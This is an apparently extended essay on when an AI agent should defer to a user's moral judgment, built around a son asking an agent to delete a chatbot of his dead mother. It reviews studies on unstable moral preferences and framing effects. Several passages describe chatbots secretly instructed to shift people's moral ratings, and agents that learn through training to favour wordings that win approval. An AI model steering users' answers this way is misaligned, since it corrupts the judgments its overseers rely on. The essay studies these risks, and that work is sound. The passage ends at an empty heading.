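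An earlier, smaller experiment gives a clearer idea of why people change their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used the same sort of kidney question in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 19 people in its first study and 52 in its second. In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy enough that over 99% of all choices favoured the same patient, and individuals stuck to their own choice at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they stuck to their usual choice only 86% to 88% of the time. Some people never changed their answer on these pairs, while others chose each patient about equally often. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

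Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in under 2% of the trials with repeated pairs. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. For one pair, these took about 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five facts and people's answers to it were still 99% stable.

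The results fit better with the idea that people waver when the options seem nearly equal to them. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact, then scored the patients using those weights. On the controversial pairs, people wavered more when the two scores were close (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Keswani and colleagues later found that people also wavered more on difficult choices, and that those who took more of the facts into account wavered more.

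Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas change by a similar amount. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), participants judged the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, between 8% and 20% of them switched their answer on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

*How stable are moral judgments* (2022), the researchers' blog post on the study, reports that answers to these dilemmas were not unusually unstable compared with results from other instruments for measuring moral judgment, even though the dilemmas are difficult by design. This doesn't contradict the kidney studies, which compared easy and hard cases in a single format, but it suggests that some instability comes with moral questions in general, or with surveys about them.

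*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) looked at moral dilemmas and two standard questionnaires about morality, and found that people's answers shifted in ways that changing their minds for good reasons could not easily explain.

None of these difficult cases is unprecedented. Hospitals already have written policies for allocating kidneys, and anyone who joins a survey about kidney allocation already has opinions on drinking, children and waiting one's turn. The hard pairs are hard because familiar considerations conflict, whereas in the chatbot case people don't yet know which considerations apply. The stability studies are therefore indirect evidence about unsettled questions, and it isn't obvious in which direction to correct their results. The son might waver more than the participants did because he has less to go on. He might also settle on the first comparison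 that occurs to him and repeat it every time, in which case his answers would be stable but no more likely to be right.

### Which answer should an AI follow?

Unstable answers cause problems for a model that learns from them. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (the correlation was −0.12). They then split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their models. 147 people were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, and about 50 fell into each of the two mixed groups.

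They trained several predictive models on the choices. One kind was trained on a single person's data, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. Another was GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained further on half of everyone's pooled choices. Its gap was only 5 points, but it was less accurate than the individual models for every group. The individual models also tended to get worse with time for the unstable group, with errors rising significantly as participants moved further from the training session in three of the four sessions tested.

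Part of this is unavoidable, since no model can fully predict a choice that is partly random. Deciding what the model should have learned is harder. Keswani and colleagues ask whether, when a person's moral preferences change, an AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one, some combination of them, or something else.

They think that whether the earlier or later answers are the better guide depends on why the preference changed, which the choices alone often don't show. People whose answers were stable tended to use fewer facts as the sessions went on and to lean more on the one they cared about most. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, which would favor the earlier ones. The people who were unstable on both measures kept using many facts and changing the weight they gave them.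 Perhaps they had not formed a view yet, or they preferred to think each case through afresh.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about their reasons in the same kind of case. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of those said more information about the patients might change their decision. People made the task manageable by ignoring some facts or giving the patients points. A study that only asked people to choose between patient A and patient B would miss most of this.

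An agent that defers faces the same question as soon as it asks twice. Suppose the son says "delete" on Monday and "keep" on Thursday. By convention, the latest instruction counts. That is sensible for a restaurant booking, but it doesn't work if the agent obeyed him on Monday, because by Thursday the chatbot is gone. An agent that consults has an easier time because it treats each answer as evidence. If the son is equally reliable on both days and his answers are independent, they cancel and the agent's credence returns to where it began.

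Asking several times and taking the majority answer would remove some of the random variation, though it would annoy the son. It would not reduce any steady bias.

### What intuition learns from

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene argues more generally that people's quick moral judgments are unreliable in new situations. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), he accepts that these intuitions can be smart, because they store the results of trial and error by individuals, by cultures and over the course of evolution. An animal that is born afraid of its predators benefits from what happened to earlier animals. But such learning works well only if past cases represent the ones to come and the feedback matches what people ultimately value. Fishing in the Caribbean, for example, may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not to fish through the ice in Manitoba.

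Much of this learning is "model-free", a term from computer science. A model-free learner remembers how well a type of action has turned out instead of working out the consequences each time. The resulting reaction can draw on years of experience and still be inflexible in the moment. Most people feel worse about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five than about flipping a switch that diverts it onto one man. They can overrule the feeling about pushing, but they can't make it go away. Greene says such intuitions can give "the right answers to the wrong questions". He thinks this one reflects a long history in which violence of that kind usually did harm, whereas in the footbridge case it saves lives.

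Greene was replying to the philosopher Peter Railton, who is more optimistic. Railton imagines a defence lawyer who senses that her careful, detached style is losing the jury, drops it and wins. She couldn't have explained at first what she had noticed, but years in court had taught her to notice it. Railton also defends people's reaction to a well-known story about a brother and sister who have sex once, with contraception and no bad consequences. People condemn the pair but struggle to say why. Railton argues that the siblings recklessly risked their relationship, and that people with sound intuitions would sense this even though no harm resulted.

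Greene regards the disagreement as mainly one of emphasis. Railton's lawyer had a long career of trials to learn from, and the siblings' story is about family life, which everyone has some experience of. Neither example shows that we can trust an intuition about a kind of thing that didn't exist when the intuition formed.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached similar conditions from research on professional judgment. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, and Klein for studying experts who relied on it successfully. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that an intuition is likely to be good when the environment is predictable enough and the person has been able to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting are fairly predictable. The future prices of individual shares are close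 to unpredictable, so even an experienced investor's confident intuition about them is unreliable.

The son doesn't meet the second condition at all. He has never deleted such a chatbot, and he wouldn't learn much from deleting this one. He might feel relieved or awful afterwards, but he couldn't tell from either feeling whether the chatbot had been able to suffer.

A new case undermines an intuition when a regularity the intuition depended on no longer holds. Newness alone is not enough. Almost every chess game reaches a position that nobody has seen before, yet a master can still see a good move at once, because the rules stay the same and the position is made of familiar parts. Throughout human history, anything that begged in fluent sentences to go on living was a person who could suffer. A chatbot built from someone's messages may produce the same sentences without being able to suffer,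 and the son has had no occasion to adjust his reaction to them.

### Large numbers

A sensible moral reaction can fail in unfamiliar cases, such as those involving large numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked groups of Americans what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People told that the plan would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88.

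The first group's answers imply a value of 4 cents a bird, so saving 200,000 birds would be worth $8,000 at that rate. That needn't be the right figure, because people have limited money and may care less about each additional bird. But the third group's average was about 90 times lower, and a limited budget doesn't explain why saving a hundred times as many birds should add only $8.

People probably imagine one exhausted bird covered in oil and offer an amount that reflects how bad that makes them feel. This works well enough in everyday life, where the suffering a person can do something about usually involves a few individuals. Nobody gets feedback that would teach them to feel a hundred times worse about 200,000 deaths than about 2,000, so neither Greene's conditions nor Kahneman and Klein's are met.

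If an AI system asked people about choices on this scale, their answers would have the same problem. Suppose a company hosts 100,000 chatbots of dead relatives and its maintenance agent asks a manager whether to erase them. Her judgment about any one chatbot may be sound, but she would probably feel about as uneasy about erasing all of them as about erasing one. The agent can tell her the number and she can multiply, but she would then be using explicit reasoning to correct her intuition.

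Multiplying has its own risks. Adding up welfare leads to the repugnant conclusion, which Armstrong worries about and most people recoil from: a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with very good lives. Some philosophers say this reaction repeats the bird mistake. Nobody can imagine how much good so many lives contain, they argue, so the horror should be disregarded. Others say the horror is the best evidence that the theory is wrong. Both sides can agree about how people think about large numbers and still disagree about which judgment to keep.

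### Wei Dai's argument about human values

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that all this is an instance of a well-known problem in machine learning. Learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs found or designed to make them go wrong. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be any better. He once thought people had the equivalent of software bugs, behaving oddly in rare cases. He now thinks people probably behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, whose edges are hard to find, and often behave badly outside it.

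Dai's claim is stronger than Armstrong's observation that people have a training distribution. He thinks new technology could soon put people in situations outside that distribution, where their answers would be close to random. In his view, people's values apply to their mental models of situations, not to the physical facts. If a situation is too strange for someone to model, they can't evaluate it at all. A person who had no idea what a chatbot was could hardly have a moral view of deleting one. The son's difficulty is milder, since he can form several models of the situation and reach an answer with each.

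Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that the comparison with machine learning adds much. He agrees that people sometimes behave badly by their own considered standards, and he doesn't think many researchers would deny it. But he asks what else the analogy offers, because the problem and its available remedies look quite different in detail from security flaws in machine-learning systems and their remedies. The remedies he mentions include learning how to deliberate well and what kinds of pressure corrupt people's values.

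Dai replies that the analogy should change how much people trust human judgment. People who expect only rare bugs in human judgment will rely on it by default and watch for exceptions. If they instead expect it to make sense only for a small range of questions, they will want a reason to believe that a question falls within that range. The analogy alone doesn't establish which attitude is right, because it doesn't show how small the range is. The kidney studies don't show this either, since they stay well within ordinary experience.

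Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thinks the analogy is weaker than it seems. He expects quick intuitive judgments to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside current environments, but he doesn't expect the same of explicit reasoning. People can notice that a situation is strange and slow down, whereas an image classifier returns a label regardless. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. He added that machine-learning systems at the time could fail on inputs very close to their training data.

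His point fits the birds, where arithmetic works equally well for 2,000 and 200,000. It applies less clearly to questions like the son's. When engineers reason about something new, they can usually test the result, since a bridge built on bad reasoning falls down, but there is no comparable test for reasoning about whether the chatbot's request counts. Dai grants that explicit reasoning might eventually lead to correct moral judgments, given enough time and discussion with well-meaning people. But he thinks it can often be wrong in the meantime, and that perhaps only a few people are good enough at it to reach those judgments. Some extremely persuasive arguments may also be wrong, which matters more if an AI supplies the arguments.

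### Can gut reactions check bad theories?

One commenter on Dai's ideas took nearly the opposite view to Shah's, arguing that reflection is the dangerous part, because it can lead anywhere, and that instincts are the safety check. If someone's grand theory of society implies that a golden age requires killing a whole class of people, it is good if they instinctively feel that killing so many people is wrong.

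Dai answered with an example similar to the chatbot one. Suppose someone running a game on a very powerful computer finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May they shut it down? May they do so if they save its state first, even if they don't intend to resume it? Does it matter if the same creatures exist in other copies of the game? Few people would trust their intuitions on all of these questions. Dai added that refusing to shut the game down isn't automatically safe, since keeping it running could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

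Another commenter tried to answer the questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". On this principle, shutting down the only copy is wrong, saving it first is acceptable if someone might resume it, and identical copies are expendable. Dai objected with a case in which two creatures live on separate, completely isolated computers, and one can get a small reward by destroying the other. The principle gives it no reason not to, since it never had access to the other's knowledge. Dai thinks this can't be right, because the creatures' own experiences should count and the principle leaves them out.

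Here an explicit principle gave definite answers where intuition gave none, and an intuition then exposed a gap in the principle. But that intuition was about a case even more alien than the original game, so by Dai's own argument it is suspect. He might say that it rests on a familiar judgment, that someone's experiences matter even to those who never meet them, and that the strange setting only isolates this judgment. That seems reasonable, although people who defend the footbridge intuition can say much the same.

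Dai came to think that quick intuition and explicit reasoning should check each other, with a feeling of confusion when they disagree. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction. For example, a son who wants the chatbot gone may feel that it is only a program and also find good arguments that it is. The check also fails if the person is so confident in one that they ignore the other. Even when it works, the person learns only that something is wrong. Dai admits that it isn't clear what someone who is confused about their own values can safely do next.

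This suggests that if the son says "delete", an agent in his house could ask whether the decision also feels right. If he hesitates over his reasons, the agent could suggest waiting a week. A conflict between his feeling and his reasoning would be a sign that his answer is unreliable. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it is reliable, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want.

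### What would count as a mistake?

All of this assumes that a person's moral judgment can be wrong, and one of Dai's critics asked how it could be. An image classifier that labels a turtle a rifle is wrong because the image shows a turtle. But if the aim is to give people what they value, their values are the standard, and it is hard to see what else those values would have to match. The same critic doubted that people's values would lead them to answer randomly in alien situations. Someone faced with two very strange outcomes would more likely be indifferent between them. If they later came to prefer one, they would probably have learned a fact about it without changing what they value.

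Another critic argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, nobody can solve the problem. If they can, the critic said, then their complete values, including the ones they use to spot the misfires, were sound all along, and an AI that modelled them accurately would be safe too. But people may be able to identify a misfire only after years of thought, or after the damage is done, and an agent that needs an answer this week can only get the one the son is able to give by then.

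Dai replied that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thinks the reaction a person happens to have to something far outside their experience is closer to the value caused by the cosmic ray. He leaves open whether there is an objective morality that would settle such cases, or a right way to extend people's more solid values to them.

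For many purposes, a person's other judgments are a good enough standard for deciding whether their answer was a mistake, and no outside moral truth is needed. Someone who offered $88 for 200,000 birds, and then learned that another group had offered $80 for 2,000, might well say that they had made a mistake. They might instead say that they had wanted to make a contribution to wildlife and had never meant to pay by the bird. In that case the number of birds was irrelevant to them, and their answer was not a mistake by their own standards.

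This test can show that two judgments conflict, but it can't determine which one to give up. Suppose the son would erase his mother's chatbot but would be horrified to hear that his sister had erased one of him. He could resolve the conflict by sparing his mother's chatbot or by caring less about the one of him. If there is a fact about whether such chatbots can suffer, one of these choices may be a mistake. If the question is indeterminate, he has to decide which judgment to live by, and he may do so for the first time when he answers the agent.

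## When the answer depends on how the AI asks

If the son forms his view while he answers, the agent's question helps shape it. The agent has to decide which facts to mention, what to call the chatbot, which options to offer and in what order. It then acts on his answer. Developers may also train the next version of the agent on such answers, and the wording of today's question could then affect what a later agent learns about people's values.

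None of this requires a dishonest agent. It could put the question like this:

"You asked me to delete the program you made from your mother's messages. It produces text in her style, and nobody has shown that it feels anything. It takes up storage you pay for. Your sister would rather keep it. Shall I go ahead?"

Or it could put it like this:

"Your sister talks to the chatbot most evenings and has asked me not to delete it. It writes the way your mother wrote, it has asked to keep running, and nobody has shown that it feels nothing. This is the only copy. Do you still want me to delete it?"

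Every statement in both versions is true. The first leaves out the chatbot's request and the missing backup, and the second leaves out the storage bill. A son who has no settled view could easily say yes to the first and no to the second.

### How far wording moves moral judgments

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of a framing effect in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first programme, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but 72% of people chose the first programme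 when they read about lives saved, and only 22% did when they read about deaths.

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found a similar effect in 1996 with the runaway trolley. People were more willing to divert it when the wording was about saving the five workmen than when it was about killing the one on the side track.

Framing effects are usually smaller than the one Tversky and Kahneman found. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options in positive or negative terms. When different people read the two versions, their judgments differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. If opinion would otherwise be evenly split, that is roughly 60% approving under one wording and 40% under the other.

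The true effect is probably smaller. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and many of the published results were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the effect fell to 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%. The effect was about as large whether or not the scenario put lives at risk, so it doesn't seem to be specific to life-and-death choices.

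The language of the question may also affect the answer. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled 19 papers covering 9,672 people. They found that people were slightly more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge by overall results, when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. The average difference was 0.23 standard deviations. It appeared in dilemmas about harming someone directly and personally, but not reliably in everyday moral evaluations.

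An agent also chooses how much detail to give. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to do some good. Each person saw one version of each dilemma. A vivid description of the suffering at stake made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule, and spelling out the benefits added about 8 points. Replacing a stranger with someone close added about 12 points, although that changes the facts of the case, not just its framing.

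The same researchers gave the dilemmas to 22 language models, and nearly all shifted in the same direction as the people. But the models didn't reliably shift on the same dilemmas. Across six models, each from a different provider, the correlation between a model's shifts and people's ranged from −0.12 to 0.61, depending on the model and the type of detail. An agent that tried two drafts of a question on itself could therefore miss a difference that would matter to the son. Newer models may predict people better, but a system that can predict which wording will sway someone can also use that wording to sway them.

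### Do most judgments survive a change of wording?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the meta-analysis, has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without further support. If someone calls an act right under one wording and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one judgment is mistaken. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the reliability of moral intuitions depends on how often rewording changes the judgment.

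One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Some participants read first about lying to a stranger and last about lying to a friend, while others read the versions in the opposite order. Lying to the friend seemed worse to 88% of the first group and 66% of the second. She infers that order had a 22% chance of determining a participant's judgment. Across the significant framing effects she collected, the average was about 20%, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She is inclined to think this is good enough for at least provisional trust. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable error rate was 45%.

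McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't give the chance that a particular person would have answered differently. The 22-point gap could mean that 22% of people would switch in the expected direction and nobody the other way, or that 32% would switch one way and 10% the other. The gap is therefore the smallest share of people who could be switching, so 80% is better read as an upper estimate of how many judgments hold.

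To find out whose judgments change with the framing, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Demaree-Cotton's estimate also leaves out the disease problem and the original trolley experiment, because those studies asked people what to do rather than what was morally right. She notes that questions about choices seem to produce larger framing effects. An agent that asks "Shall I delete it?" is asking for a choice, so its wording may affect the answer more than her estimate suggests.

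Her argument is weakest for unsettled questions. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect when people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. The moral studies mostly used strange dilemmas with no obvious right answer, so she expects everyday judgments to be steadier than the ones she analysed. That is a reasonable defence of the belief that torture is wrong, but it implies that framing should have the most effect where people have no firm view. The chatbot case is mixed, because the son has no settled attitude to such chatbots but cares a great deal about his mother.

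Suppose the 20% figure did apply to the son. If the question has a correct answer, someone whose answer flips with the wording gets it right under one wording and wrong under the other. If the agent picks a wording at random, the son's reliability *r* can't be above 0.9 even if he is otherwise infallible. If the wording happens to favour the wrong answer, the limit is 0.8. With the payoffs assumed earlier, *r* must exceed 0.8 for obeying him to beat storing a copy.

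The agent's two descriptions also differ in several ways. If three differences each had an independent 20% chance of deciding the answer, the chance that at least one did would be about 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility and says she knew of no research on how several frames combine.

Framing can also change how strongly people hold an answer without changing the answer itself. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this is a problem in its own right, even if people's verdicts are fairly stable. An agent that asks the son and gives more weight to a firm "delete" than to a hesitant one would be affected even if he never changed his verdict.

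### Chatbots that set out to change moral judgments

A chatbot can also argue with people, which doesn't happen in framing experiments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to change people's moral judgments. Their results cover 53 people, with an average age of about 23, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 to 9. They then discussed four events with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept the conversation away from morality.

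The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's initial rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven people came back about two weeks later.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

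The most worrying result is that the shifts lasted. Teng and colleagues describe them as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings after two weeks weren't significantly different from those right after the conversation. On average, people judged the events more or less harshly but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, so they didn't go from condemning the events to excusing them, or the reverse.

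The sample was small, and only 26 people had any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Letting the first rating set the direction is also a problem, because an unusually high or low rating is likely to be less extreme the next time, even if nobody says anything. The average for the neutral conversations wouldn't reveal this, because it combines high ratings that would fall with low ratings that would rise. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but a study that chose the direction at random would be more convincing.

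The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it no more convincing than one that talks about something else.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did assign people at random. They noted that most earlier studies had asked people to imagine talking to a language model or had shown them fixed messages. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one from overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the versions and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again.

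People who talked with the rule-based version gave more weight to rules, and those who talked with the other version gave more weight to consequences. Both changes were still there two weeks later, although the first had shrunk somewhat. In a second experiment, the changes also affected how people evaluated social and political policies. The two-week result in the first experiment is harder to interpret, because people judged the same dilemmas they had discussed. Some may have remembered a conclusion about a particular case without changing their general outlook.

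The researchers in both studies deliberately built in the influence. An agent asking whether to delete a chatbot hasn't been told to influence anyone, so these results show that a conversation can influence people, but not how often an ordinary question does. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is closer to the son's situation because each of their versions had a moral outlook. An agent with its own view might argue from it in much the same way without anyone having planned it.

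The evidence on unintended framing is less direct. The older framing experiments show that wording can change a judgment even when nobody is arguing for anything, but researchers chose those wordings for their contrast, and the wordings an agent would naturally use may differ less. However, training could turn harmless variation in wording into a systematic bias. Suppose 60% of people approve an action under one wording and 40% under another, and developers reward the agent for finishing tasks without complaints. The first wording earns more reward, so the agent will learn to use it more, even though nobody intended to influence the answers.

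### When answers echo the AI's leaning

The model from earlier can include this influence. Suppose the agent's credence *q* is above 0.5, so it leans toward deletion, and its wording leans the same way. Let *s* be the share of answers that merely echo this leaning. In those cases the son says "delete" whatever the truth is, and obeying him is worth the same as acting without asking, 2*q* − 1. In the other cases he answers independently, and obeying him is worth *q* + *r* − 1. On average, deferring is therefore worth

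*s*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *s*)(*q* + *r* − 1).

In the table, *q* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.9, where *r* is now the son's reliability when he answers independently. The last column gives the credence the agent should have after the son says "delete".

| *s* | Value of obeying | Wrong deletions prevented per 100 cases | Credence after "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 27 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.80 |
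| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 |

When every answer is an echo, the son prevents no mistakes, so asking gains nothing. In general, asking adds (1 − *s*)(*r* − *q*) to the value of acting alone. Echoes shrink this gain but don't turn it into a loss as long as *r* is above *q*. Asking also takes the son's time, though. If interrupting him subtracts 0.05 from the gain, asking is worthwhile here only when fewer than three-quarters of his answers are echoes.

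Echoes do more damage when a wrong deletion is permanent and counts as −10. With the same *q* and *r*, obeying a son who always answers independently is worth 0.33, which is better than leaving the chatbot alone. Obeying an echoed "delete" is worth −2.3. If more than about one answer in eight is an echo, leaving the chatbot alone is better than asking and obeying.

An agent that doesn't know about the echoes will also become too confident. With half the answers echoed, it should be 80% sure after hearing "delete", but it will be 95% sure because it has counted its own opinion twice. Echoes can also mislead developers. If half the users echo the agent and the other half guess, 75% will approve the deletion. In the logs this looks like a clear majority, although none of the users had a view of their own.

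Sons who echo the model repeat its mistakes, so they also weaken the earlier argument that sons are less likely than copies of one model to all make the same mistake.

A "no", by contrast, is as informative as it would be without any framing, because if the agent leans toward deletion, nobody says "keep" as an echo. With the numbers above, that answer should lower the agent's credence from 0.7 to about 0.21, whatever *s* is. An agent could use this by wording its question to favour the option it can reverse. If it stresses the reasons to keep the chatbot and the son still says "delete", his answer is unlikely to be an echo. However, some sons who would have been right to delete will give in and keep it. The agent would also be slanting the question on purpose, which the son might reasonably resent if he found out.

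### Remedies

The agent could ask under both descriptions and act only if the answers match. A son who only follows the wording will contradict himself, which shows the agent that he is echoing it. In the example with half the answers echoed, suppose the agent obeys consistent answers and stores a copy when they conflict. Storing a copy was worth *q* − 0.2, which is 0.5 here. The average is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, slightly better than the 0.5 from asking once.

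This assumes that the second answer is as open to framing as the first. A son who said "delete" an hour ago may repeat it to avoid seeming fickle, and a check that relies on contradiction would miss him. It would still catch some people, since McDonald and colleagues found that judgments shifted even in experiments where the same participants saw both wordings. The shift was 0.67, on a measure that isn't comparable with the earlier 0.50. Matching answers also show only that those two wordings made no difference. If neither mentions that the sister could keep her own copy, the son may give the same answer both times without considering that option.

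Another option is to have two AI advocates argue opposite sides. This would help if their influence cancelled out, but the experiments give some reason to doubt that it would. In Lyu and colleagues' study, each version strengthened one kind of moral reasoning and left the other roughly unchanged. Someone who talked to both might come to care more about both rules and consequences, and find the decision harder. The advocates may also not be equally persuasive, since one side often has more vivid material. For example, the sister's evenings are more vivid than a storage bill. And if both advocates are copies of one model, they are likely to overlook the same considerations.

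The agent could have someone else write the question. The sister would be a poor choice on her own, but the siblings could agree on a statement of the facts before the son answers. Failing that, developers could write standard wordings in advance, so that the agent can't learn which phrasing gets a quick "yes". But a single standard wording would push every household in the same direction. Drawing at random from several would make the errors less uniform and let developers see how much the wording changes people's answers. The agent would still decide when to ask and whether a case fits the standard question.

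Finally, the agent could tell the son that he agreed to delete "the program" but refused once the agent mentioned the chatbot's request, and ask whether the request should count. He can then think about the difference instead of unknowingly reacting to it. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect participants' intuitions about which features of a scenario matter morally. If that holds more widely, "Should its request count?" may be a better question than "Shall I delete it?".

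It may not hold for a question like this one, because nobody has settled whether a chatbot's request counts. Making people aware of an influence also doesn't always remove it. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues even when the users had been warned about the bias. Showing someone his own contradiction is more specific than a general warning and might work better, but he still has to decide which of his two answers to keep.

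### Why no wording is neutral

The agent can't avoid all this by giving a complete and balanced description, because any description has to begin with something and call the chatbot something. "Program" suggests property, "likeness" suggests a portrait, and "she" would treat the chatbot as a person before the son had thought about whether it is one. A longer description can include more facts, but he will give more attention to some than to others, and mentioning a fact at all suggests that it matters.

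The choice of options also matters. If the agent offers only "delete" and "keep", it hides the possibility of storing a copy, just as surveys about self-driving cars hide other possibilities when they force a choice between two crashes. If the agent offers to store a copy, many people will probably choose that as a compromise. The agent also decides what happens if the son doesn't reply, and either default favours one of the siblings.

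When a question is familiar, people can at least agree on which differences are mere wording. A patient faces the same risk whether a doctor says that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Demaree-Cotton points out that calling a difference a frame presupposes a view about what is morally relevant. In a dilemma about shooting one person to save others, 19% of participants without philosophical training said the shooting was obligatory when the shooter would be "you", and 53% said so when it would be a man called Jim. Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect, but Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is one, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

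The chatbot's request raises the same difficulty. If it is only text that imitates a plea, mentioning it is an emotional appeal, but if it expresses something like a wish, leaving it out withholds the most important fact in the case. The agent can't tell whether it has framed the question fairly until it decides whether the request matters, and it asked the son partly because it couldn't decide that.

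Some philosophers and psychologists also argue that supposedly equivalent wordings carry different information. A son who reads "Shall I remove the program?" may infer that the agent sees no serious objection. If he trusts the agent, it is sensible for him to follow its apparent opinion. The agent makes a mistake only if it then treats his answer as independent support for that opinion. It could state its opinion openly, so that both of them know what he is responding to, but this might make him more likely to echo it.

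### Asking without corrupting the answer

Extending his comparison between human values and machine learning, Wei Dai suggests that an AI trying to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for inputs that make their values misfire. The AI may face many choices it can't settle alone and not know how to ask for help without the risk of corrupting the person it asks. If it is very cautious, it might be unable to act, or might make many poor decisions because they seem safe, but if it is less cautious, it might corrupt the person despite trying hard not to.

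One of Dai's critics thought that a well-aligned AI would avoid this, because if people object to having their values corrupted, an AI that shares their values will object too. The critic added that a very intelligent AI would see the danger at least as clearly as Dai does. Dai answered that many people may care less about this than he does, and that in some designs their AIs would care only as much as they do. He also doubted that he would be safe himself if AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up moral thinking.

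The critic's reply also assumes that the AI knows what corruption is. Carlsmith thinks the related concept of manipulation is still poorly understood. Direct brainwashing is an obvious case, but he gives emotional rhetoric as an unclear one. He expects highly capable AIs to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. He therefore expects these AIs to face dilemmas about manipulation that human practice hasn't prepared anyone for.

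An agent that could predict the son's answer to every wording would learn nothing from asking him, since choosing the wording would amount to choosing the answer. Some wordings might still respect his judgment more than others, but identifying them requires a view of what counts as manipulation. Carlsmith concludes that AIs will have to extend the concept of manipulation to new cases themselves, in ways people would endorse. He thinks sufficiently advanced systems will eventually be able to do this, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to. The agent could ask the son which of its two descriptions he considers fair, but he would have to read one before the other, and the order could affect his answer.

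## Deferring to the individual user

The agent has to ask somebody, and the son is the obvious person because he built the chatbot, pays for the storage and gave the order. He can offer some things that a stranger can't, though he has no special insight into whether the chatbot can suffer.

### What the son can offer

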